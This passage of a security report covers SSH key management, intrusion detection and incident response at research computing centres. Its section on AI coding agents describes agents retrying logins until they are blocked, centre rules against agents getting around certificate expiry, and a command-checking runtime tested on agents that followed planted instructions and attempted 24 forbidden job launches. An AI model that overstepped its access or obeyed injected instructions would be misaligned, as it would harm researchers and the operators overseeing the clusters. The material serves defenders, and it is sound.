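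Agent hijacking also remains possible while a certificate is valid. NERSC's recommended client settings turn agent forwarding on, although users can already move between its machines without a key. The setting is probably there for outside services, since NERSC tells users to forward their agent if they want to reach GitHub from its systems. A researcher who forwards an agent holding a one-day NERSC key and a five-year-old GitHub key exposes both, and the GitHub key will still work after the NERSC key expires.

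The certificate authority's private key is the most valuable key at the site because anyone who copies it can sign certificates for any account that accepts them, with any expiry date, until administrators remove the authority from every server. Isambard runs its signing service in a public cloud, separate from the supercomputer, so root access on a login node does not give an intruder access to the signing service.

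Certificates would make it easier to abandon a weak algorithm. If the doubts about Ed25519 prove justified, a site can stop signing Ed25519 keys, and every ordinary certificate for one will expire within a day or so, without anyone having to search for old entries. But the authority must not use a weak algorithm either, because every certificate it issues contains its public key, and an attacker who calculated the matching private key could log in as anyone.

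Logins also depend on the sign-in system working. BriCS's *Archived issues* describes a fault, resolved by February 2026, that stopped some users getting certificates because the system had no project or user name for them.

### Jobs that outlast the certificate

A training job keeps running after the certificate expires, because the scheduler runs it without an SSH connection. But every site that requires a daily sign-in has to make some exception for automated work that must log in again, such as a nightly transfer to another centre.

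NERSC issues longer-lived keys after reviewing the request. In 2019, Singer gave one week as an example of a longer lifetime. Only named users could obtain such a key, and their permission to do so typically ended after a year.

CSCS gives automated programs their own accounts. CSCS's *Service Accounts* explains that the program presents a stored API key, a secret for use by software, and receives a certificate valid for one minute. A thief who copies the API key can request a new certificate every minute, so the short lifetime gives limited protection. The main benefits are that the script doesn't use the researcher's personal account and the centre can replace a stolen API key in one place.

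bwHPC, the shared computing programme of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, lets automated programs log in without a second factor but restricts what they can do. Each such key may run only one command, given with its full path, from listed addresses, and an administrator has to approve it. These are the familiar authorized_keys restrictions, moved into a registry with a review step. Of these arrangements, bwHPC's gives a thief the least, since the key is of little use outside the task it was made for.

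Some users find ways around the daily sign-in. *sshproxy-rust Documentation* describes an unofficial client for NERSC that stores the user's password and the secret that an authenticator app uses to generate one-time codes, so the user can fetch a new key with a single command. University of Stuttgart's *Logging into clusters* warns that storing the two together is pointless. A thief who obtains both can keep requesting new keys until the user notices, whatever lifetime NERSC sets for each key.

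### Central key registries

With a central registry, users upload their public keys to a website and the servers accept only those keys. The keys usually don't expire, but the centre knows who registered each one and can remove it from every server at once.

Canada's Niagara cluster made registered keys the only way to log in after a pilot of about four months. To prepare users, its staff held drop-in sessions and announced "brownouts", periods when they restricted password logins. Ponce and van Zon published the weekly share of users who logged in with keys, which reached 86% in mid-December and then fell to 78% over the holidays. The series ends at 100% only because passwords no longer worked. Ponce and van Zon call the adoption smooth, but their figures measure how people logged in, not how many accounts intruders misused before and after.

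MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre, which has more than 1,000 users, used to add keys that people sent by e-mail. *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2019) describes the web portal that replaced this process. Users sign in through their home organisation and edit their own authorized_keys file, and the portal checks new keys for known weaknesses. The centre had enrolled 93% of its active users, defined as those who had run a job in the previous six months, excluding temporary classroom accounts.

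Prout and colleagues report "only positive feedback" but no survey. They also found that a growing share of users no longer asked for SSH, because the portal offers notebooks and a terminal in the browser. Browser access may reduce key sprawl more than a better way of registering keys would. However, a key that the portal has placed in an authorized_keys file keeps working after the user's home organisation closes their account, unless the centre also closes the cluster account. Prout and colleagues list automatic account termination among the benefits, but if that step fails, the key still works.

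A registry also fails to control access if the servers still accept keys from users' own files. According to NEMO's *SSH Configuration Issue Fixed* (2026), the login nodes of a cluster at the University of Freiburg had mistakenly accepted keys from local authorized_keys files as well as from the registry. A key that an intruder had added to one of those files would also have worked. Any site with a registry can check for this by trying to log in with a key that exists only in a local file.

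The supercomputing centre at Jülich has required users to state the network addresses from which each registered key may log in. This makes a copied key much less useful to a thief elsewhere. But researchers whose home network address changes must allow a wide range, and an intruder at another centre can still use the key if its owner listed that centre.

Rented GPU machines often start with the older system. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the customer normally chooses a public key when starting a machine, and Amazon places it in an authorized_keys file on that machine. Deleting the key from the Amazon account later does not remove it from machines already running. Amazon also offers a login service that works more like a certificate, making a public key available to the machine for only 60 seconds.

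Before-and-after figures on break-ins are rare. The University of Florida's *Authentication With MFA* reports 99.7% fewer compromised accounts since the university introduced a second factor. That figure covers university accounts in general, where stolen passwords are the obvious danger, so it can't show what happened to stolen SSH keys. Almost all the other reports were written by people who built the systems they describe, though some are candid about the difficulties. *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, an account of NERSC's rollout, calls it a success but says the harder problems were "largely social rather than technical".

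### Keys in a security token

Since 2020, OpenSSH has supported keys held in a security token, a small device that usually plugs into a USB port. The private key file on the laptop is useless without the token, so malware that copies the whole .ssh directory, as in the PyTorch and LiteLLM thefts, gets no usable login key from that file. By default the token signs only after its owner touches it, and the signature records the touch so that the server can check for it.

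A token also makes agent hijacking much slower. The script at Matrix.org planted keys on many machines during a single login. If the developer's key had required a touch, the script would have needed a separate touch for each machine, and most people would have wondered why the token kept blinking. As with confirmation prompts, an intruder can still time a request to match an expected login, and a single touch is enough to plant an ordinary key on another machine.

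Smartcards similarly protect keys from being copied. At Lincoln Laboratory, users with a US government smartcard can use the key on it for SSH. Many such cards require a PIN only once and then sign without further confirmation, so an intruder may be able to use a forwarded agent while the card stays in the reader.

Sites limit how often they ask for a second factor, because people who open dozens of connections a day don't want to confirm each one. At RWTH Aachen University, users with a registered key need their second factor only once every 10 hours (Cramer, 2024, *Access to CLAIX and Using multi-factor Authentication*). MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, has required a second factor since August 2025. After the first login, further connections share the existing one without another prompt, until 30 minutes pass with no open connections (MIT CSAIL, *SSH Access*). Both arrangements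 make a second factor bearable, but malware on the laptop can use the same grace period.

The algorithms are a newer concern. The two key types that OpenSSH introduced for tokens both use 256-bit elliptic curves, which have been in doubt since December 2026. Many tokens can't take new firmware, so a site that has just handed out several hundred may have to buy replacements.

### Rules on agent forwarding

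Matrix.org set its servers to refuse agent forwarding after the 2019 intrusion. Research centres more often leave forwarding available and try to make it unnecessary. *HPC Café SSH* (2024), from the NHR@FAU computing centre in Erlangen, tells users to disable forwarding and provides a ready-made ProxyJump configuration. This is only advice, and a user who needs to fetch code from GitHub may well turn forwarding back on.

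The design of the jump host can enforce part of the rule. CSAIL's jump host accepts proxied connections but not interactive logins, so users cannot forward an agent to it. The CSCS guide explains ProxyJump first, but as an alternative it shows users how to log in to the jump host with a forwarded agent and continue from there. This exposes the agent on a machine that every user passes through, and its only obvious benefit is a shorter configuration file.

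A central key registry can make agent forwarding necessary. On LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, users cannot create keys in their .ssh directory. When a course participant asked how to move from one login node to another, the answer in *Exercises 1 (2026)* was to forward the agent. NERSC avoids this with host-based trust between its machines. An intruder in one user's account can then move between those machines as that user, but users don't have to expose an agent that also gives access to other centres.

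### AI agents that operate clusters over SSH

Coding agents work poorly with these login systems. MIT CSAIL's *Agentic Coding Best Practices* explains that they try to open a connection whenever they need one, when nobody may be there to confirm the second factor. The agent then keeps retrying until the laboratory's servers block the machine it runs on. CSAIL advises users to open a connection by hand first and to tell the agent to stop and ask if the connection fails.

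Centres disagree about how much access an agent should have. NERSC explains how to connect Claude Code with the user's one-day key and renew the key when it expires. LUMI's *AI agent guide* reminds users that every command runs under their own account and is their responsibility. Duke University lets agents run commands on a compute node. Isambard is much stricter. BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* tells users to keep the agent on their own computer, never to give it a password or private key, and not to let it run commands without review. The agent may suggest a command, which the user then checks and runs. The centre's access terms also forbid attempts to get around certificate expiry, "including by AI agents".

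These rules depend on users following them. On a login node, the key and account are the same whether a person or an agent typed the command.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) proposes enforcing such limits in software. Metere works for Enclawed, which develops the system. The researcher logs in once by hand, with whatever second factor the site requires, and later sessions reuse that connection. The system's own SSH sessions accept only servers whose host keys are already known, which protects against impostor servers. They also disable all port forwarding and agent forwarding, so the researcher's SSH agent is not exposed to the cluster.

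They don't limit what the AI agent does on the cluster with the researcher's account. For that, the system checks each SSH command before the agent can run it:

- The destination must be on the site's list of permitted hosts.
- The command may not forward anything, load another configuration file or use options outside a short approved list.
- The remote part of the command must pass the same policy as a local command.
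- Batch scripts must come from a designated directory, where the system can read its own copy first.

The system rejects any job launch that it cannot fully parse. While writing these rules, Metere found a gap in the existing checks. An agent could change directory before submitting a job, and the system would then check one script while the scheduler ran another with the same name. The system now rejects relative script paths after a change of directory.

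In the SSH test, a 16-process simulation ran to completion while the operator monitored it over four sessions. But the "laptop" and the "cluster" were the same computer, and a stand-in replaced the SSH client because no SSH server was available. The test therefore couldn't show how the design handles a real second factor or a dropped connection. In a separate experiment, 16 AI agents followed planted instructions and attempted 24 forbidden job launches. The system blocked all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. These results are good evidence for the command check on the tested policy, though they provide little information about SSH.

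Other malware running under the researcher's account could also use the shared connection directly, bypassing the check. A researcher could not use the system as designed on Isambard, because BriCS forbids giving an agent a persistent connection.

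## Detection studies: finding misused keys and cleaning up

A login with a stolen key looks normal to the server because the signature is valid and the account's owner is allowed to log in at any hour. In their 2011 talk *Credential wars*, Krous and Sharma of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory explain that the theft usually happens at another institution, the intruder often connects from a place where the user works, and SSH encrypts whatever follows. A planted key is no easier to notice because, according to USENIX, the user's password stays the same and alerts about password misuse never go off. When an intruder hijacks an agent, the login comes from a cluster the owner is using at that moment.

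In October 2010 an intruder got into a Berkeley Lab cluster that required one-time passwords. According to Krous and Sharma, a user had logged in properly from a university machine and left the connection open. The intruder, who had root access on that machine, then typed commands into the user's terminal. The cluster's records showed one genuine login, and investigators found the intruder's tool only by searching the university's network logs.

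### What a server can record

| Record | What it can reveal | Why it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Key fingerprint | A key that has never opened this account before, or one key that opens several accounts | A stolen key has the usual fingerprint |
| Source address | A login from a new country or from another centre's login node | Researchers travel, and malware can connect from the owner's laptop |
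| Time | A login while the owner is asleep | Automated transfers also run at night |
| Change to an authorized_keys file | A planted key, as soon as the intruder adds it | Users add keys for good reasons |
| Access to an agent socket | One user's process opening another user's socket | An intruder in the owner's account looks like the owner |

Current versions of OpenSSH log the fingerprint, address and time of each key login by default. For the last two rows, administrators have to set up extra monitoring, such as the Linux audit system. Anyone with root access can delete local logs, so each server should send copies to another machine immediately.

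MITRE's detection guidance for SSH hijacking recommends looking for several users or processes sharing an agent socket, unusual access to .ssh directories, and movement between machines without a matching login. It gives no thresholds or test results, and it needs adapting. It recommends watching the temporary directory, but OpenSSH 10.1 moved agent sockets to the home directory. A missing login is a good sign that someone is typing into an open session, as at Berkeley, but a hijacked agent produces a new login at the destination. A root process connecting to a researcher's agent on the login node is probably the better signal, because few administrative tools need to do that.

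A single record rarely proves anything, so investigators combine several. In one of Krous and Sharma's examples, a network monitor reported that a server had downloaded C source code from an unusual site. Network records showed an SSH connection at about the same time, and the system log showed that a user had logged in from that address for the first time. A search of the user's files then found traces of an exploit. The intruder had become root and installed an altered SSH server that was collecting passwords.

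### Twenty years of incidents at NCSA

The best public data from a research centre come from NCSA in Illinois. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines NCSA's reports on 227 successful attacks between 2002 and 2022. The intruders most often got in through a valid user account, a category that covers stolen passwords as well as keys.

Yang and colleagues also had 115.6 million alerts that NCSA's network monitor, Zeek, produced between 2018 and 2022. Eleven of the successful attacks fell in that period:

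| How the attack began | Attacks | Found through Zeek | Found by users or other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised user account | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Software flaw, open service or internal misuse | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All four attacks that Zeek missed therefore began with a compromised account. It caught the other three attacks that began this way because of what the intruder did next, such as scanning other machines or sending spam. Eleven attacks are too few for a reliable detection rate, and the study left out alerts from monitoring on the servers. But this pattern would be expected if the intruder's login looks normal.

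Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, only 1,114, or about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks. A single break-in through a badly configured database accounted for 1,101 of those. About half of all alerts had a harmless explanation, such as NCSA's own security scans. Staff discovered 66% of the attacks on the day they began, but investigations took 53 days on average.

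*On Preempting Advanced Persistent Threats Using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Cao, 2019) describes PULSAR, a system designed to find the few important events, which was tested at an anonymous computing centre. PULSAR gives each event a weight based on how often it, or the sequence it belongs to, appeared in past attacks, then combines the weights to estimate how far an attack has progressed. In one exercise, 15 of the day's 97,327 events belonged to a staged attack. PULSAR kept monitoring while the intruder scanned for open services and looked up the system version. It recommended stopping the intruder only when they put source code in temporary memory and compiled it, the last step before they became root.

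Cao trained PULSAR on 60 past incidents and tested it on 60 others, and it identified 91.7% of the test incidents before any data were lost. It also stopped eight of ten new staged attacks before the intruder compromised the system, and the other two before the intruder could remove data. During a month of normal operation, it reduced about 94,000 events a day to 1,885 that needed analysis.

These are good results against intruders who try to become root. They are weaker evidence that a site could detect someone who logs in with Ben's key and copies his checkpoints, because that person may never compile an exploit. Compiling code is also ordinary work on a cluster, so a site would have to measure false alarms among its own users.

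Cao, Kalbarczyk and Iyer argue in *Security Testbed for Preempting Attacks against Supercomputing Infrastructure* (2024) that malicious code can do unusual harm on a shared, openly connected cluster, whereas public clouds isolate their customers in separate virtual machines. Their 2025 workshop paper, *Dynamic Factor Graphs for Attack Preemption*, describes a testbed in the live traffic of an NCSA supercomputer.

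### Reading the session at NERSC

NERSC took a more intrusive approach and modified the SSH server itself. Encryption ends at the server, so the modified program can record what users type and what appears on their screens. Campbell's *Local System Security via SSHD Instrumentation* describes the system in about 2011, when it covered roughly 350 machines, 4,000 users and 52,000 logins a day.

The server sends each event to a separate analysis machine. Some commands raise an alarm immediately, while others do so only in combination. The system also compares key fingerprints with lists of stolen keys that centres share. Campbell reports that it revealed about three dozen compromised accounts, but gives no false-alarm rate or count of missed intruders, and says the results are closer to anecdotes than to a controlled test. With the monitoring in place, remote commands took only about 0.6% longer.

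One recording shows two intruders sharing a session and chatting as they worked. They created an unencrypted key and put it in the account's authorized_keys file, which gave them access to every machine that shared the home directory. They reached 19 machines but never became root. In the login records alone, this would have looked like a user moving around the cluster as normal.

The system also records requests for agent forwarding, which an ordinary OpenSSH server doesn't log by default. After a break-in on a login node, staff could check these records to see whose agents the intruder could have used and whom to warn first.

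Recording sessions reduces users' privacy. NERSC warns users that the recordings may include passwords, and that it also records sessions they open from NERSC to other institutions. It therefore advises against passing through its systems on the way to other sites, though using ProxyJump avoids the problem.

### Hopper: looking for chains of logins

Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021), in *Hopper*, used only login records, which most organisations already keep. Their system, Hopper, links logins into paths and looks for two properties:

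- Somewhere along the path, the person switches to someone else's credentials.
- The path reaches a machine that the person who started it has not used recently.

If Ben logs in to a server and someone then logs in from there to a database under Anna's name, Hopper infers whether Ben or Anna made the second login. If Ben clearly switched to Anna's account, Hopper raises an alert if the database is new to him. If Anna was also on the server within the past 24 hours, the second login could be hers, so Hopper calculates how unusual the login path is.

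Hopper scores a path on three measures: the rarity of the rarest login before the possible switch, the rarity of the rarest login from the switch onwards, and how rarely anyone has travelled between the two ends of the path. For each measure, it calculates the share of past paths that were more common, then multiplies the three shares. A path rarer than 99%, 98% and 95% of past paths on these measures scores 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.92. Hopper raises an alert if the score is at least as high as the lowest score among the past month's most suspicious paths, a group whose size depends on how many alerts the staff can check.

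The test used 784 million logins between 2,327 machines at the storage company Dropbox, from January 2019 to April 2020. Filtering out printing, routine automation and similar events left 3.5 million. The data included an exercise by Dropbox's own attack team but no known real attacks, so Ho and colleagues added 326 simulated ones.

| Result | Hopper | Best earlier method, set to find as many attacks |
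|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 309 of 327 (94.5%) | 309 of 327 (94.5%) |
| False alarms in 13 months | 3,560 | 27,927 |
| False alarms per day | About 9 | About 71 |

In one simulation, the attacker used a system administrator's forwarded agent to reach a server that managed SSH keys. Hopper ranked this path among the ten most suspicious of the month, because people rarely made those logins. Nine of the 18 attacks it missed followed routes that the real users often took. It missed the other nine because of errors in the records about machines and their owners.

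A company's security team can manage nine false alarms a day, but it would have checked 3,560 of them over 13 months to find the one attack that Ho and colleagues had not simulated.

### How far this carries over to clusters

Hopper worked well partly because Dropbox's network was simple. Most people went straight from their laptop to the server they needed, and over 90% of machines received logins from ten or fewer others. Ho and colleagues warn that the number of possible paths can become unmanageably large when many people log in to shared servers and then connect to other machines. Even at Dropbox, gateways used by several administrators caused many of the false alarms.

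A login node makes this much worse. Suppose 200 people have logged in to it during the past day, and there have been 50 logins from it to a shared data server. A new login from the data server could continue any of those 50, and each of the 50 could continue any of the 200, which gives 10,000 possible paths if user names don't narrow them down.

Some key misuse has neither of Hopper's two properties. An intruder who uses Ben's stolen key to open Ben's account and copy Ben's files never switches credentials and may never visit a new machine. When someone hijacks an agent to enter another centre, each centre records only half of the path.

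Hopper can also miss automated attacks, because it was designed for intruders who make each login by hand. Ho and colleagues describe how malware could wait on a shared server until the 24-hour limit has passed, then act when someone logs in, so that Hopper attributes the next step to that person. The script at Matrix.org also waited for a login.

The method is more promising for the management side of a cluster, where a few administrators use a few machines in regular ways. For ordinary users, narrower rules may work better, such as an alert when a key opens an account for the first time or when a root process connects to a user's agent. These rules are easy to try, but none of these studies tested them separately.

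### Auditing authorized_keys files

An audit can find leftover entries that nobody is misusing yet. Ylonen and colleagues set out a clean-up procedure for large organisations, which a research centre can adapt:

1. Make sure every server logs key fingerprints, and keep the logs for at least a year.
2. Collect every file that can grant access, including the legacy authorized_keys2 and any others named in the server's configuration. Cover root, shared accounts, closed accounts, accounts on individual nodes and the images used to reinstall nodes.
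3. Calculate each key's fingerprint, and list the accounts that accept it and any restrictions.
4. Match each key to a person or an automated job. Ask users to confirm their own keys.
5. Compare the list with the login records.
6. Back up each file, then remove the entries that have no owner or purpose.

Ylonen and colleagues recommend moving all keys to a directory that only root can change before anyone assigns owners, so that the list doesn't change during the work. A centre that lets users edit their own files can instead collect the keys again every week and examine the differences. Ylonen and colleagues also treat an entry as a possible backdoor if nobody can find its private key, but this test doesn't suit a research cluster, because most of the private keys are on laptops that the centre cannot search.

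| Who owns the key | Used in the past year | Not used in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Current member, who confirms it | Keep it, with restrictions if it serves an automated job | Ask whether it is still needed, and set an expiry date |
| Former member | Find out at once who is using it | Remove it |
| Nobody known | Treat it as a possible intrusion | Block it, then remove it |

The main danger in removing a key is breaking an unattended job. A nightly job may still use a departed student's key to copy telescope data, and the first sign that it has stopped could be a gap in the archive weeks later. Ylonen and colleagues advise watching the logs for 6 to 12 months before removing unused keys. Six months of logs have about a 50% chance of missing a job that runs once a year, so a full year is safer. The wait applies only to keys that look inactive. An unknown key in use from an unfamiliar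 address needs attention the same day.

Before deleting a key, administrators can put it on the server's revocation list, which is easier to undo. A weekday morning is a better time for this than a Friday afternoon. OpenSSH logs each refused attempt and the address it came from, so staff can trace forgotten jobs that still use the key. If a job is legitimate, they can take the key off the list and give the job its own restricted key.

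### Responding to a compromised laptop

Suppose malware copies Ben's private key on Monday and the intruder adds a key of their own to his cluster account an hour later. On Wednesday Ben notices, creates a new key and deletes the old one from authorized_keys. The intruder's key still works, and so does any session they have left open. If Ben created the new key on the same laptop, the malware can copy that one too. His old key also still works at the other centres where he has not removed it.

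A safer response starts with disconnecting the laptop from the network and keeping it for investigators. Ben and the administrators then work from clean machines, in this order:

1. Block new logins to Ben's accounts and end every open session. NCSA's incident procedure disables compromised accounts in all cases. Staff also need to check scheduled tasks and batch jobs, because a program that is still running can add another key.
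2. Revoke every key that was on the laptop or in its agent, at every site that accepts it. Ben's known_hosts and client configuration files, ideally from a backup, help to list the sites. Certificates that have not expired need revoking too.
3. Search for entries that the intruder added. The search should start from the earliest date the malware could have been active and cover every account Ben could reach, including shared ones.
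4. Replace his other secrets, such as passwords, GitHub tokens and cloud credentials, and only then give him a new SSH key.

Administrators deal with open sessions first because an intruder who is still connected can undo the later steps. They replace secrets late because anyone who still controls a machine Ben uses can steal the new ones, as happened in Linköping in 2004. Cancelling the old tokens and cloud credentials shouldn't wait, though, because thieves may try them within hours. A second person can cancel them while the administrators deal with the sessions.

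Ending all of Ben's jobs may destroy a week of training. If staff can confirm that a job's script matches a clean copy, they may let the job finish. Otherwise they should stop it, because a checkpoint is easier to recover than an account in which a hostile program is still running.

In the third step, administrators should compare authorized_keys files with backups instead of relying on modification dates, which an intruder can change. They should also check that deleted keys are gone. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes an intruder who set special attributes on an authorized_keys file to make the planted key hard to remove. Administrators should compare shell start-up files, SSH settings and training scripts with backups too, because any of them can run a program that puts the key back.

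If the intruder became root on the login node, cleaning Ben's account is not enough. Staff have to reinstall the node, check every home directory it mounted and warn everyone who forwarded an agent there. They should also send the other centres the fingerprints of the stolen and planted keys, the source addresses and the times, so those centres can search their logs before deleting them.
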